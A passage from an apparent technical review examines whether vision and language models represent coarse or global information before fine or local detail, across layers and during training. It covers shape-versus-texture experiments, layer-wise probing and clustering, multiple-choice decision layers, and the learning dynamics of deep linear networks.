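Experiments with real objects point the same way. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on 40 black silhouettes. The right label was among the network's five most probable answers for 20 of them, so the outline alone gave it some information. To find out which part of the outline mattered, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that the network classified correctly and made two versions of each. One version rearranged the object's parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. The other kept the overall shape but had a saw-toothed edge. A separate group of ten people saw each version.

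| Version | VGG-19, right label in top five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The network's errors are consistent with reliance on local contours. It often classified the jagged silhouettes as curly-haired dogs such as poodles. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have no access to global object shape.

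That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Six silhouettes is a small sample, and a jagged edge adds a conspicuous local feature as well as removing an old one, so it might overwhelm information the network holds about overall shape. Baker and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a network may contain shape information even when its answers depend on something else. Rearranging the silhouettes also made the network less confident in the right label, which was on average 2.26 times as probable for the intact versions. The experiment does show that VGG-19's outputs depend far more on local contours than human answers do.

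A later experiment on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, supports the distinction between what a network could extract and what its training leads it to extract. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, made pictures of 256 small striped elements. In half of the pictures, 12 elements lined up to form a long curve, and in the rest they pointed in random directions. The researchers fitted a linear probe at each layer to detect the curve. With random weights, no layer's probe exceeded 60% accuracy. After training on ImageNet, the best layer reached 68%. After further training on the curve task, the deep layers exceeded 90%, and the best reached 94.3%.

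An early layer of this last network reached only 59.6%. The long curve became readable late in the network, as expected from the growth of receptive fields. The low 68% figure shows that recognising ImageNet's objects does not much depend on assembling long contours, even though the architecture can do it.

### Two objects from the same pieces

The silhouette experiments can't cleanly separate reliance on shape from failure to use texture, so a network can look more sensitive to shape only because it has become worse at using texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly. Since the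 local content is the same in both, a network that ignored the arrangement would tend to give the same answer twice and so fail the pair. With nine categories, guessing succeeds on one pair in 81.

The study tested 86 networks. BagNets, convolutional networks whose units respond to patches at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, while ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The highest scores came from vision transformers trained without labels or by matching pictures to captions. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted the score poorly. A transformer trained on labels scored 23.6% and SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on captions, scored 77.8%, although both classified about 75% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

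They then used the same pictures to find the layer at which the arrangement of the pieces starts to matter more than the pieces themselves. They measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair: the same pieces in two arrangements, different pieces forming different objects, and different pieces forming the same kind of object. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring transformer, activations in the early layers were most alike for pictures with the same pieces. Just beyond the midpoint, activations for pictures of the same kind of object became more alike than those for pictures of different kinds. By the final layers, sharing the same pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, activations for pictures with the same pieces were the most alike at every layer.

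Doshi and colleagues also tested which connections DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, needs for the anagrams. One layer at a time, they restricted each patch's attention either to patches within one or two steps or to patches further away. Cutting off the distant patches reduced the score sharply, most of all in the middle layers, while cutting off the nearby ones changed little.

Processing is local first and global later, even in a network that could combine information from the whole image at once. But the attention experiment is weaker evidence about the first layers than about the middle ones. Each cut affected only one layer, so a patch could still get information it missed in an early layer from the next one. The class token also kept access to every patch throughout.

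### Noticing a changed layout

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to reverse the parts-before-whole order. They used texture synthesis to make two versions of a photograph that keep its local patterns but randomise its layout. The network passes a trial if the original's activation is the most different of the three, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. In vision transformers trained on labels, heads in the early layers scored close to 100%, and the score fell in deeper layers.

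One explanation is that this test requires much less of a network than the anagrams do. Early activations record what is at each position, so any large rearrangement changes them, whether or not the network could tell a wolf from an elephant by its arrangement. An early layer can therefore hold information about the whole layout before the network has identified what the layout depicts. The two synthetic pictures may also share traces of the synthesis that a photograph lacks, which would let an early layer single out the photograph without using the layout.

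The decline in later layers is harder to explain away, and it depended on the training objective. Transformers trained by masked autoencoding, which means reconstructing hidden parts of a picture, kept their sensitivity to layout almost unchanged through the layers. Those trained to match pictures with captions lost a little at the end. Training either kind further to classify ImageNet pictures substantially lowered the final score. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also scored far higher with masked autoencoding than with labels alone. Training on class labels therefore seems to make both types of network retain less information about layout.

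A proposed remedy helped on one test but not the other. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most active 20% of units raised one ConvNeXt's score from 62.1 to 88.1. Doshi and colleagues found that a similar restriction made networks favour shape over texture but did not improve their anagram scores. DINOv2 models, which are among the best at anagrams, did significantly worse on the layout test than models trained by masked autoencoding or on captions. These differences make more sense if detecting a change of layout and recognising an object by its layout are separate abilities.

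### Finding groups without labels

In the category sense, the question is whether a network separates animals from artifacts (man-made objects) before it separates beagles from basset hounds. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, studied this in ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network. They ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs through it, 300 from each of 300 classes, and treated each photograph's activations at a given layer as a point in a high-dimensional space, where photographs that the network represents similarly lie close together.

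Density-peak clustering finds groups among these points without using any labels. It first estimates how crowded the space is around each point i, as

ρ(i) = k / (N V(i))

where N is the number of points and V(i) is the volume of the region that reaches out to the point's k-th nearest neighbour. A point is a peak if it has a higher density than all its k neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of a denser point. Every other point joins the same group as its nearest neighbour of higher density.

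Random variation creates many small false peaks, so the method merges two peaks when the dip between them is too shallow. A peak remains separate only if

log ρ(peak) − log ρ(dip) ≥ 2Z √((4k+2) / (k(k+1)))

where Z sets how confident the researcher wants to be. With k = 30 and Z = 1, for example, a peak must be about twice as dense as the dip beside it. Only after this step do the researchers check which photographs each group contains.

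| Layer | Depth | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the pixels) | 0 | Two large groups, roughly light and dark pictures |
| 34 | 0.22 | A single group |
| 97 | 0.64 | Two large groups, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 142 | 0.93 | The same two, which hold 97% of the pictures |
| 145 | 0.95 | Some smaller groups, such as arachnids, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | 0.97 | Many more groups, such as birds, insects, ships and buildings, and some single classes |
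| 152 | 1.00 | About one group per class |

The network first separates light pictures from dark ones. This division reflects a simple statistic of the input, and the network removes it within 34 layers. The useful divisions then appear from coarse to fine. The coarse ones can still be seen in the last layer, where the groups for related dog breeds are closer to each other than to those for other animals.

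### How strong the coarse-to-fine result is

The network separates animals from artifacts, but imperfectly. Doimo and colleagues measured how well its groups matched the categories with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random match and 1 for a perfect one. For animals and artifacts, the index rose to 0.22 by layer 142. If the two groups and the two categories were all the same size, about 73% of the pictures would be in the group where their own category predominates, compared with 50% by chance. The index for the 300 classes stayed near zero until layer 142 and then rose to 0.55.

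Density peaks show the divisions that dominate a layer's activations, but a layer can also hold weaker information that forms no peak. In the same study, about 10% of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours at layer 142 belonged to its own class. Chance would give 0.3% with 300 equally common classes, and perfectly separating animals from artifacts would raise that to only about 0.7%. The layer therefore held a good deal of information about individual classes, although the clustering found no groups for them. By layer 152, the share of same-class neighbours had reached about 72%.

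How sudden the change looks also depends on the measure. Each layer's similarity to the output rose steadily from the early layers when the researchers used another measure, linear CKA. ResNet-152 thus becomes organised by coarse category well before it becomes organised by class, but the detail probably builds up more gradually than it appears to in the table. The equivalent test with probes would compare coarse information with the remaining detail at each layer, as described earlier.

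In other ResNets and in VGG networks, too, the share of neighbours from the same class stayed near zero for many layers and rose sharply near the end, though less abruptly in networks trained on simpler image collections with only ten classes. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found a similar hierarchy in a vision transformer, but the groups emerged more gradually and were already present in the middle of the network. In iGPT, a transformer that learned to generate images without labels, the groups did not correspond to ImageNet's categories at all, although pictures of the same class were still close neighbours in its middle layers.

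### Why local features and coarse categories can both come first

BagNets show that a small patch can be enough to identify a coarse category, and small patches evidently contain a lot of information about quite narrow categories too. A BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide chose the right label out of 1,000 for 41% of ImageNet pictures, and one limited to 33 pixels reached 61%, although both were close to guessing on the anagrams.

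The two orders also apply to different layers of the same network. In ResNet-152, edges and textures appear within the first few layers. The two large groups appear much later, at layer 97, where the theoretical receptive field is already wider than the whole 224-pixel picture. The narrow classes follow in roughly the last ten layers.

ResNet-152 is also one of the five networks in which Jacob and colleagues found no global advantage for Navon figures. A network can therefore sort pictures from coarse to fine without giving overall shape as much weight as people do. In EVA-CLIP, by contrast, the kind of object and the arrangement of its pieces became important together, since the anagram pictures provided few other cues.

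Baker and colleagues suggest that animals are harder than artifacts to tell apart by local contours, because many animals have similar contours and differ mainly in proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body. If so, some of the finest distinctions may depend most on global shape.

### How far training changes the order

Training can't alter the receptive fields of a convolutional network, but it can change which information the network keeps and how early that information becomes easy to read. In cascade learning, for example, engineers train the first layer with a temporary classifier attached, then freeze it, add the next layer and repeat. Ordinary training instead adjusts all the layers together to improve the final output.

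Each layer in a cascade must support a classifier immediately, so labels would probably become readable at earlier layers than in ordinary training. It is less clear whether this would widen or narrow the gap between coarse and fine labels, because the temporary classifiers are normally trained on the fine labels. Training the middle layers on broad groups and the last layer on individual classes, which Doimo and colleagues propose as a possibility, would be a more direct way to strengthen the coarse-to-fine order.

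Another option is to remove the fine labels. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet pictures with only 2 to 64 classes. To make the labels, they found the direction in which an existing network's activations varied most and split the pictures in half along it. Each further direction split them again, so n directions gave 2ⁿ classes. Splitting by raw pixel values instead mostly captured brightness and contrast, and the resulting networks matched brain activity worse than an untrained one.

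Training on fewer, broader classes changed how the networks organised pictures. Four broad classes overlapped along the two main directions of variation in a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes, but occupied separate regions in a network trained on those four. The activations of networks trained on as few as eight classes resembled recordings from high-level visual areas in people and macaques at least as closely as those of the 1,000-class network did. These networks also agreed better with human judgements of object similarity than any other network tested, including much larger ones.

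These comparisons used only the best-matching layer of each network, so they don't show whether coarse training moves the coarse division to an earlier layer. Researchers could test Jacob and colleagues' explanation for the local advantage in trained networks by showing Navon figures to the networks that Mehta and Bonner trained. If the need to distinguish 90 kinds of dog causes the local advantage, a network trained on eight broad classes should keep more of the global advantage that VGG-16 has before training.

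## Do language models settle the general answer before the specific one?

When language models answer multiple-choice questions, they tend to settle which answers are allowed before they choose one. There is less evidence that they work out a broad category, such as "animal", before a narrow one, such as "beagle". Some details can also be read from the first layers, such as how often a letter occurs in a word.

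### Common words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues describe language models as guessing first and refining later. The guesses are the common words that dominate the tuned lens's predictions in early layers. To measure the refining, they counted how often the top guess at each layer differed from the final prediction. Almost 80% of the common-word guesses at Pythia-6.9B's first layer had changed by the last layer. Guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens changed almost every time.

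One proposed explanation for why early layers predict common tokens is that they lack context, having had little chance to combine information from different tokens. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia, so one of them is the best guess for the next token when the text is unseen.

The early guesses probably depend on the text a little. If they ignored it, about 20% of them could survive only if a single token made up about 20% of the model's final predictions. That is unlikely, because the ten common tokens together make up only a third of those predictions. In some of the surviving cases, the current word was probably enough to predict the next one, as when "of" follows "University".

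Even so, a common-word guess is global only in that it reflects how often words occur. "The" is not a rough version of "volcano" in the way that "animal" is a rough version of "beagle". Calling this step "refining" is therefore misleading, since the later layers mostly replace the guess. It is also uncertain whether the common words come from the activations or from the lens, as the earlier comparison of lenses showed.

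Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the model's final prediction first becomes its top guess. This happened around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. But if early layers nearly always favour common words, determiners would become the top guess early by chance alone.

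The experiment on facts is more convincing. When Pythia correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict after "New York". The number of layers needed therefore seems to depend on how much is still uncertain, which is different from whether the information is general or specific.

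### The options before the answer

The stronger evidence that a general answer comes first is from Gupta and colleagues' work on tasks with a fixed set of answers. They used exam questions with options A to D and three tasks with verbal labels, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each prompt began with four worked examples. At every layer, they recorded where the allowed answers ranked among the tuned lens's predictions for the next token.

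The rankings changed in two phases. The allowed answers rose to the top together, usually within the first half of the layers, then competed with each other in the remaining layers. On exam questions, Pythia's leading option kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

The patching experiment described earlier supports this account. Activations from the sentiment task changed the type of answer to an exam question only when they were patched into a later layer. Each patch changed only one token, so when the patch was in an early layer, later layers could still gather the letters from the rest of the exam prompt.

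The experiment shows that the type of answer becomes fixed partway through the network, but not that the model chooses the specific answer later. An activation that already held the final answer "positive" would have the same effect as one that held both labels. Patching activations between two multiple-choice questions with different correct letters would test this more directly.

Other work does suggest that the choice arrives late and quite suddenly. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to follow the ranking of answer letters through the layers of four models. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the model's eventual answer rises most in the ranking. Some layer must show the largest rise in any model, so the evidence for a sudden choice is the size of that rise. The table gives their results for three of the models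 on 100 common-sense questions.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Further training on similar questions raised accuracy in the two models tested, but the jump stayed at the same layer. However, the logit lens can miss information in earlier layers, so the choice may be present before the jump.

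The set of options in a multiple-choice question is a coarse version of the answer, because "C" implies "a letter from A to D" just as "beagle" implies "animal". Identifying one of about 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits. Narrowing the vocabulary to the four letters takes 13.6 of those bits, and choosing among the letters takes the other 2.

But the coarse part concerns only the form of the answer. The letters A to D are the same for every exam question, and the worked examples in the prompt show them. A model could pick out these letters without understanding anything about the question, so this is weak evidence that it grasps the gist before the details.

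### The choice and its letter

All of these measurements come from the last token of the prompt, but the model may choose its answer earlier in the text. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, fitted probes for the winning option in science questions, both at the line break after the last option and at the text "Answer: (" just before the model responds.

They then shuffled the letters without changing the order of the options or refitting the probes. At the line break, middle-layer probes still identified the position of the winning option but no longer its letter. At the answer text, late-layer probes identified the new letter. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B appear to pick an option by its content, then look up its letter.

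At the last token, the options may therefore come before the choice because the model is retrieving a decision it made several tokens earlier. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that attention in a few middle layers is responsible for the choice of letter, and that later layers then raise that letter's probability. This fits the explanation, because attention is the only part of a layer that can bring in information from earlier tokens.

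### Category hierarchies inside language models

Exam options form a hierarchy with only two levels, both given in the prompt. Real categories have more levels, and the model has to know them from training. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, using a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding.

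It approximates the model's step from an item to its parent category with a linear formula:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation for the item (such as Osaka) at one layer, and o is the activation for its parent (Japan) at a later layer. W measures how much small changes in s change o, averaged over eight examples. Each level of each hierarchy has its own W and b. Running the formula backwards from a parent gives a direction that the activations of its members should share:

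v = W†(o − b)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. To classify a new item, the researchers pick the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the item's activation. They tested this on parts of each hierarchy that they had not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the formula on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. In the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France from the activation for Paris and added the one for Germany. They counted the edit as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

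| Hierarchy | Correct parent identified | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

The method beat two simpler ones in every hierarchy. Accuracies were broadly similar in the other three models, though edits worked less well in Qwen3 14B. Language models therefore represent category hierarchies in a form that a simple formula can extract and that affects their output.

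The study doesn't show which level comes first, however. Sakata and colleagues read the items at only one layer per model, chosen for its overall score (layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example). Each formula also covers only one step, from Osaka to Japan or from Japan to Eastern Asia. Testing the order would require reading both "Japan" and "Asia" from the activation for Osaka at every layer.

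### Broad and narrow categories across the layers

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) provide evidence on this order in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*. They asked five models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named animals in clusters, such as several sea animals in a row, before switching to another cluster. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation at a given layer makes the model more likely to say.

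Words for a category, such as "water", became more active in the middle layers as the model approached a switch into that category, and peaked at the switch. To test whether these words influence the choice, the researchers added a vector to the activation at one token while the model was still naming animals from another category. Some vectors represented a category label, and others represented the average of the animals in that category.

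In Gemma-2-9B, vectors for the animals worked best at layer 40, the last one tested, where the next animal came from the intended category 68% of the time. Vectors for the label worked best at layer 32 of 42, with 45% success. In most of the other models, label vectors also worked best in the middle or fairly late layers.

We would expect this result if the model chose a category and then an animal. A vector for "water" can lead to "dolphin" only if later layers still have to turn the category into an animal. Close to the output, the same vector would make the word "water" more likely. But steering would have these effects even if the model didn't normally pass through the category, so the steering result alone can't establish the order. The rise in label activity before a switch is better evidence that the category plays a part in ordinary processing.

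*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma-3-4B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, to look for features that respond to the upcoming noun. The number of features shared by several nouns of one category rose slightly after layer 15 and then stayed level until the last layer. The total number that responded to at least one noun grew from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. The researchers hypothesize that the shared features handle category-level decisions and the larger group handles specific words, though some features in the larger group may have responded by chance.

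Other measurements show no such order. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested how well 175 concepts could be detected at every layer of four models and found nearly the same scores throughout, between 0.85 and 0.92. Narrow concepts such as "bird" had some of the lowest scores, but the layers did not differ enough to suggest that broad concepts appear first. The words themselves may supply much of this information, as with the parts of speech discussed earlier.

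The layer where a distinction is easiest to detect can also depend on the model. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) probed two small models for the difference between idiomatic and conventional sentences. The probe worked best in the middle and late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, but at the input and in the early layers of Gemma-3-1B.

A diffusion language model generates text by repeatedly removing noise from the whole text, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that probes identified a word's part of speech about 58% of the time at the start of this process and 60% at the end, and the exact word about 13% and 16% of the time. The paper calls this a coarse-before-lexical pattern, but a gap in accuracy doesn't show which kind of information arrives first. Lower accuracy on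 words is expected because there are far more words than parts of speech, and neither kind of information clearly arrives before the other.

None of these studies tracks the broad and narrow labels of the same items through every layer while separating the broad information from the remaining detail. The results on animal lists come closest, and they support a broad-to-narrow order in the second half of a network, when the model is choosing its next word.

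### Letter counts in the early layers

Spelling is an example of fine detail appearing early. Language models receive tokens, not individual letters, so counting letters requires information about how each token is spelled. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

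Their activations encoded the count much more accurately. A linear probe at the word's last token could identify the count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including for words not used to fit the probe. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens exceeded 90% accuracy in the first layers. Probes could still read the count when the model's answer was wrong, but at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80% at every layer.

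The last layers then favoured default answers. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly, and its final layer raised the probability of whichever one it gave by about 7%. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right count but that components in the last layers suppress it. They found the same pattern in larger models of up to 9 billion parameters and in models trained to follow instructions.

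That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The measurements of the last layers used only prompts that the model got wrong, so a wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. These measurements help locate where the wrong answer pulls ahead, but the right answer might not have won without those layers. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model was using the count. Each token's activation may carry information about its spelling that later layers never use to produce an answer.

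The early layers do contain details, but these concern the input, whereas the experiments with options and animals concern the output. The activation at each token first describes that token and, by the final layers, predicts the next one. Details of the current word can therefore be readable in the early layers, while details of the next word emerge only near the end. Abstract information such as a category label may be strongest in the middle layers, as Leckie and colleagues found.

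### Properties of a whole answer

A model may also hold information about its entire answer before writing the first word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saved the activations from which eight models produced the first token of an answer. They then trained small nonlinear probes to predict six properties of the finished answers from those activations.

The answer's length and its number of reasoning steps were structural properties. The animal a story would introduce and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning were properties of content. The others concerned behaviour, such as whether the answer would be correct. The probes predicted all six better than chance, and mostly still did on a different dataset for the same task.

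Length and reasoning steps were most readable in the middle layers, while the animal and the chosen option were most readable in later ones. Whether the answer would be correct was about equally readable everywhere after the first few layers. This pattern is consistent with models settling the overall shape of an answer before its content, but it doesn't establish that order. The researchers measured the properties on different tasks and with different scores, and a property that is most readable in the middle layers did not necessarily become readable earlier than the others.

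Probes may also succeed by using only the wording of the question, since a request to explain the causes of a war will usually get a longer answer than a request for a capital city. Dong and colleagues argue that the differences between layers point to learned computation, because the information does not come straight from the initial word representations. But even a simple summary of the wording takes a few layers to appear at the last token, since attention has to gather it from the other tokens.

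*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to predict, before a model began to answer, how uncertain the answer would be, and compared them with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question. For questions about facts, the probes could typically make this prediction by 5% of the way through the layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, the probe at that layer did no better than the classifier, so the early onset is not evidence that the network had computed anything about its own knowledge by then. The wording of the questions could also explain the early signal for correctness in Dong and colleagues' study.

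Dong and colleagues also did not test whether the models use this information. A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and others, which Leckie and colleagues summarise, found causal evidence of planning in poetry. Before writing a line of a rhyming poem, a language model represents candidate words for the end of the line, and editing those representations changes the rest of the line to fit. The model settles a specific word before the more general course of the line, so planning ahead doesn't always mean going from general to specific.

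Finally, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate how long their answers would be before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, even when the models were given examples, and most of the models trained to follow instructions did only slightly better. Probes on the same models predicted length far more accurately. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may give better estimates.

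## Are broad distinctions learned before fine ones during training?

Networks often learn broad distinctions first, because separating animals from plants usually explains more of the training data than separating birds from fish. They also tend to learn short-range patterns, such as which words appear side by side, before patterns that span a whole sentence or picture. The same network can do both, since how broad a category is has little to do with how far apart the relevant words or pixels are. The order in which features appear across layers doesn't show the order in which the network learned them. For example, a network that separates animals from artifacts at layer 97 could have learned to do so at any point in training.

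### A network simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, wanted to explain why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. They studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as the ability to fly. It is a deep linear network, which has more than one layer of weights but no nonlinear functions between them:

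ŷ = W₂ W₁ x

Here x identifies the item, ŷ lists the predicted properties, and W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices. Training adjusts both matrices slightly after each example to reduce the squared error. A single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would give the same outputs, so the extra layer doesn't let the network represent anything new, but it does change the order in which the network learns.

If the adjustments are small, the network sees many examples before its weights change much, so learning follows the averages of the data. The average that matters is Σ, a table of how strongly each property goes with each item. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into a sum of simpler ones:

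Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode that captures one distinction. The vector v places the items along that distinction, for example with animals at one end and plants at the other. The vector u gives the properties that go with each end. The number s, the mode's strength, measures how much of the table the distinction accounts for.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose both animals move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Ignoring a scale factor that all the modes share, the animal–plant mode has a strength of √3 (about 1.73), while the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes each have a strength of 1. All four items and all six properties contribute to the animal–plant mode, but only two of each contribute to the canary–salmon mode. Broader distinctions were also stronger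 in larger hierarchies, which the researchers generated by passing properties down a family tree with occasional mutations.

### How strength determines the order

During training, the network's own version of each mode grows from almost nothing towards its full strength. Let a be its current strength. When the two layers contribute equally, each has a weight of √a, and each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. This gives

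τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale and shrinks as the learning rate rises. The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a makes growth slow at first, because each layer learns through the other and both start near zero. The solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. Setting a to half of s gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

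t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 reaches half its strength at ln(2,999)/6 ≈ 1.33, and a mode with s = 1 reaches it at ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45.

| Time | Share of the s = 3 mode learned | Share of the s = 1 mode learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 1.33 | 50% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3.45 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

A network with only one weight matrix learns all its modes at nearly the same time. Its equation, τ db/dt = s − b, lacks the factor a, so every mode reaches half strength after about 0.69τ, whatever s is. The gap between modes also depends on the size of the starting weights. With a₀ = 0.1, the two modes in the table would reach half strength at 0.56 and 1.10, much closer together.

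Learning the broad distinction first can make a network temporarily wrong about particular items. Suppose the network in the four-item example has learned the items' average properties and the difference between animals and plants, but not between the canary and the salmon. It then gives the salmon a score of 0.5 for flying, which is the correct average for the two animals. The score falls to 0 once the network learns the canary–salmon mode. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. They prove that a network with a single weight matrix never goes through this phase.

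### What the theory assumes

The exact solution requires linear layers, small random starting weights, slow learning and nearly uncorrelated inputs. Real networks depart from these conditions to varying degrees. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and image networks need nonlinear functions to recognise objects well. Saxe and colleagues cite an older simulation in which a nonlinear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. This suggests that the order can hold without linearity, although the simulation used a small, made-up dataset.

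The theory also ranks distinctions by strength, and the broadest distinction isn't always the strongest. Saxe and colleagues constructed hierarchies in which the middle or lowest level is the strongest, because the categories at that level differ sharply in their properties. A deep linear network trained on such data would learn that level first. They suggest this is one reason people learn and use names like "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin".

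### Smooth functions first

Networks also tend to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, which Rahaman and colleagues called spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They trained networks to reproduce a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest. Small changes to the weights also damaged the fit to high-frequency waves more. Fitting these waves therefore seems to require many finely tuned weights working together, which may be why networks learn them late.

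The result agrees only partly with the theory of deep linear networks, in which stronger modes are learned first. When items form a ring and neighbours share properties, the modes are waves, and those with the lowest frequencies are the strongest. But a larger amplitude would also make a mode stronger, so the theory can't easily explain why networks fit low-frequency waves with small amplitudes before high-frequency waves with large ones. That preference seems to come from the network and its training method rather than from the data.

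*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) credits two 2019 papers with proving spectral bias for very wide two-layer networks with evenly spread inputs, and later papers with extending the proof to uneven inputs. These proofs treat the network's measure of similarity between inputs as fixed during training. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) points out that they therefore give little guidance on how to change a network of ordinary width to reduce the bias. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the bias is weaker with ReLU, a common nonlinear function with a sharp kink at zero, because kinks help a network represent functions that aren't smooth.

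In these experiments, "frequency" describes how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not the size of anything in a picture. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) connected the two by testing image classifiers on patterns of different frequencies within pictures. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, most readily learned functions of the low image frequencies that are common in natural photographs. Smoothness is only indirect evidence about whether networks learn broad categories first. A smooth function gives similar inputs similar answers, which suits broad groups, but some broad groups, such as "artifact", contain things that look nothing alike.

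### Simple statistics first

Refinetti and colleagues (2023) found a similar order in image classifiers, which relied first on averages and on correlations between pairs of input values, and used more complicated patterns only later. Belrose and others (2024) tested this with artificial inputs that matched only the simple statistics of the training data. Networks handled these inputs well early in training and then lost the ability. Belrose and others also extended the idea to text, starting with the frequencies of single tokens and moving on to those of token pairs.

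Language models seem to learn simpler token statistics first. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Chang and Bergen, in which a model's predictions first matched the frequencies of single tokens, then moved away from them and toward the frequencies of longer and longer sequences. The common words that the tuned lens finds in early layers reflect the same kind of statistic, but across layers instead of over training.

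One experiment followed twelve concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe and measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the directions the probe used. They subtracted the result for a probe trained on arbitrary labels and called the difference Concept Energy. In the larger model, Concept Energy for the probabilities of single tokens and token pairs rose from step 16, while values for the other concepts stayed near zero until at least step 32. Concept Energy for grammatical and semantic labels, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.

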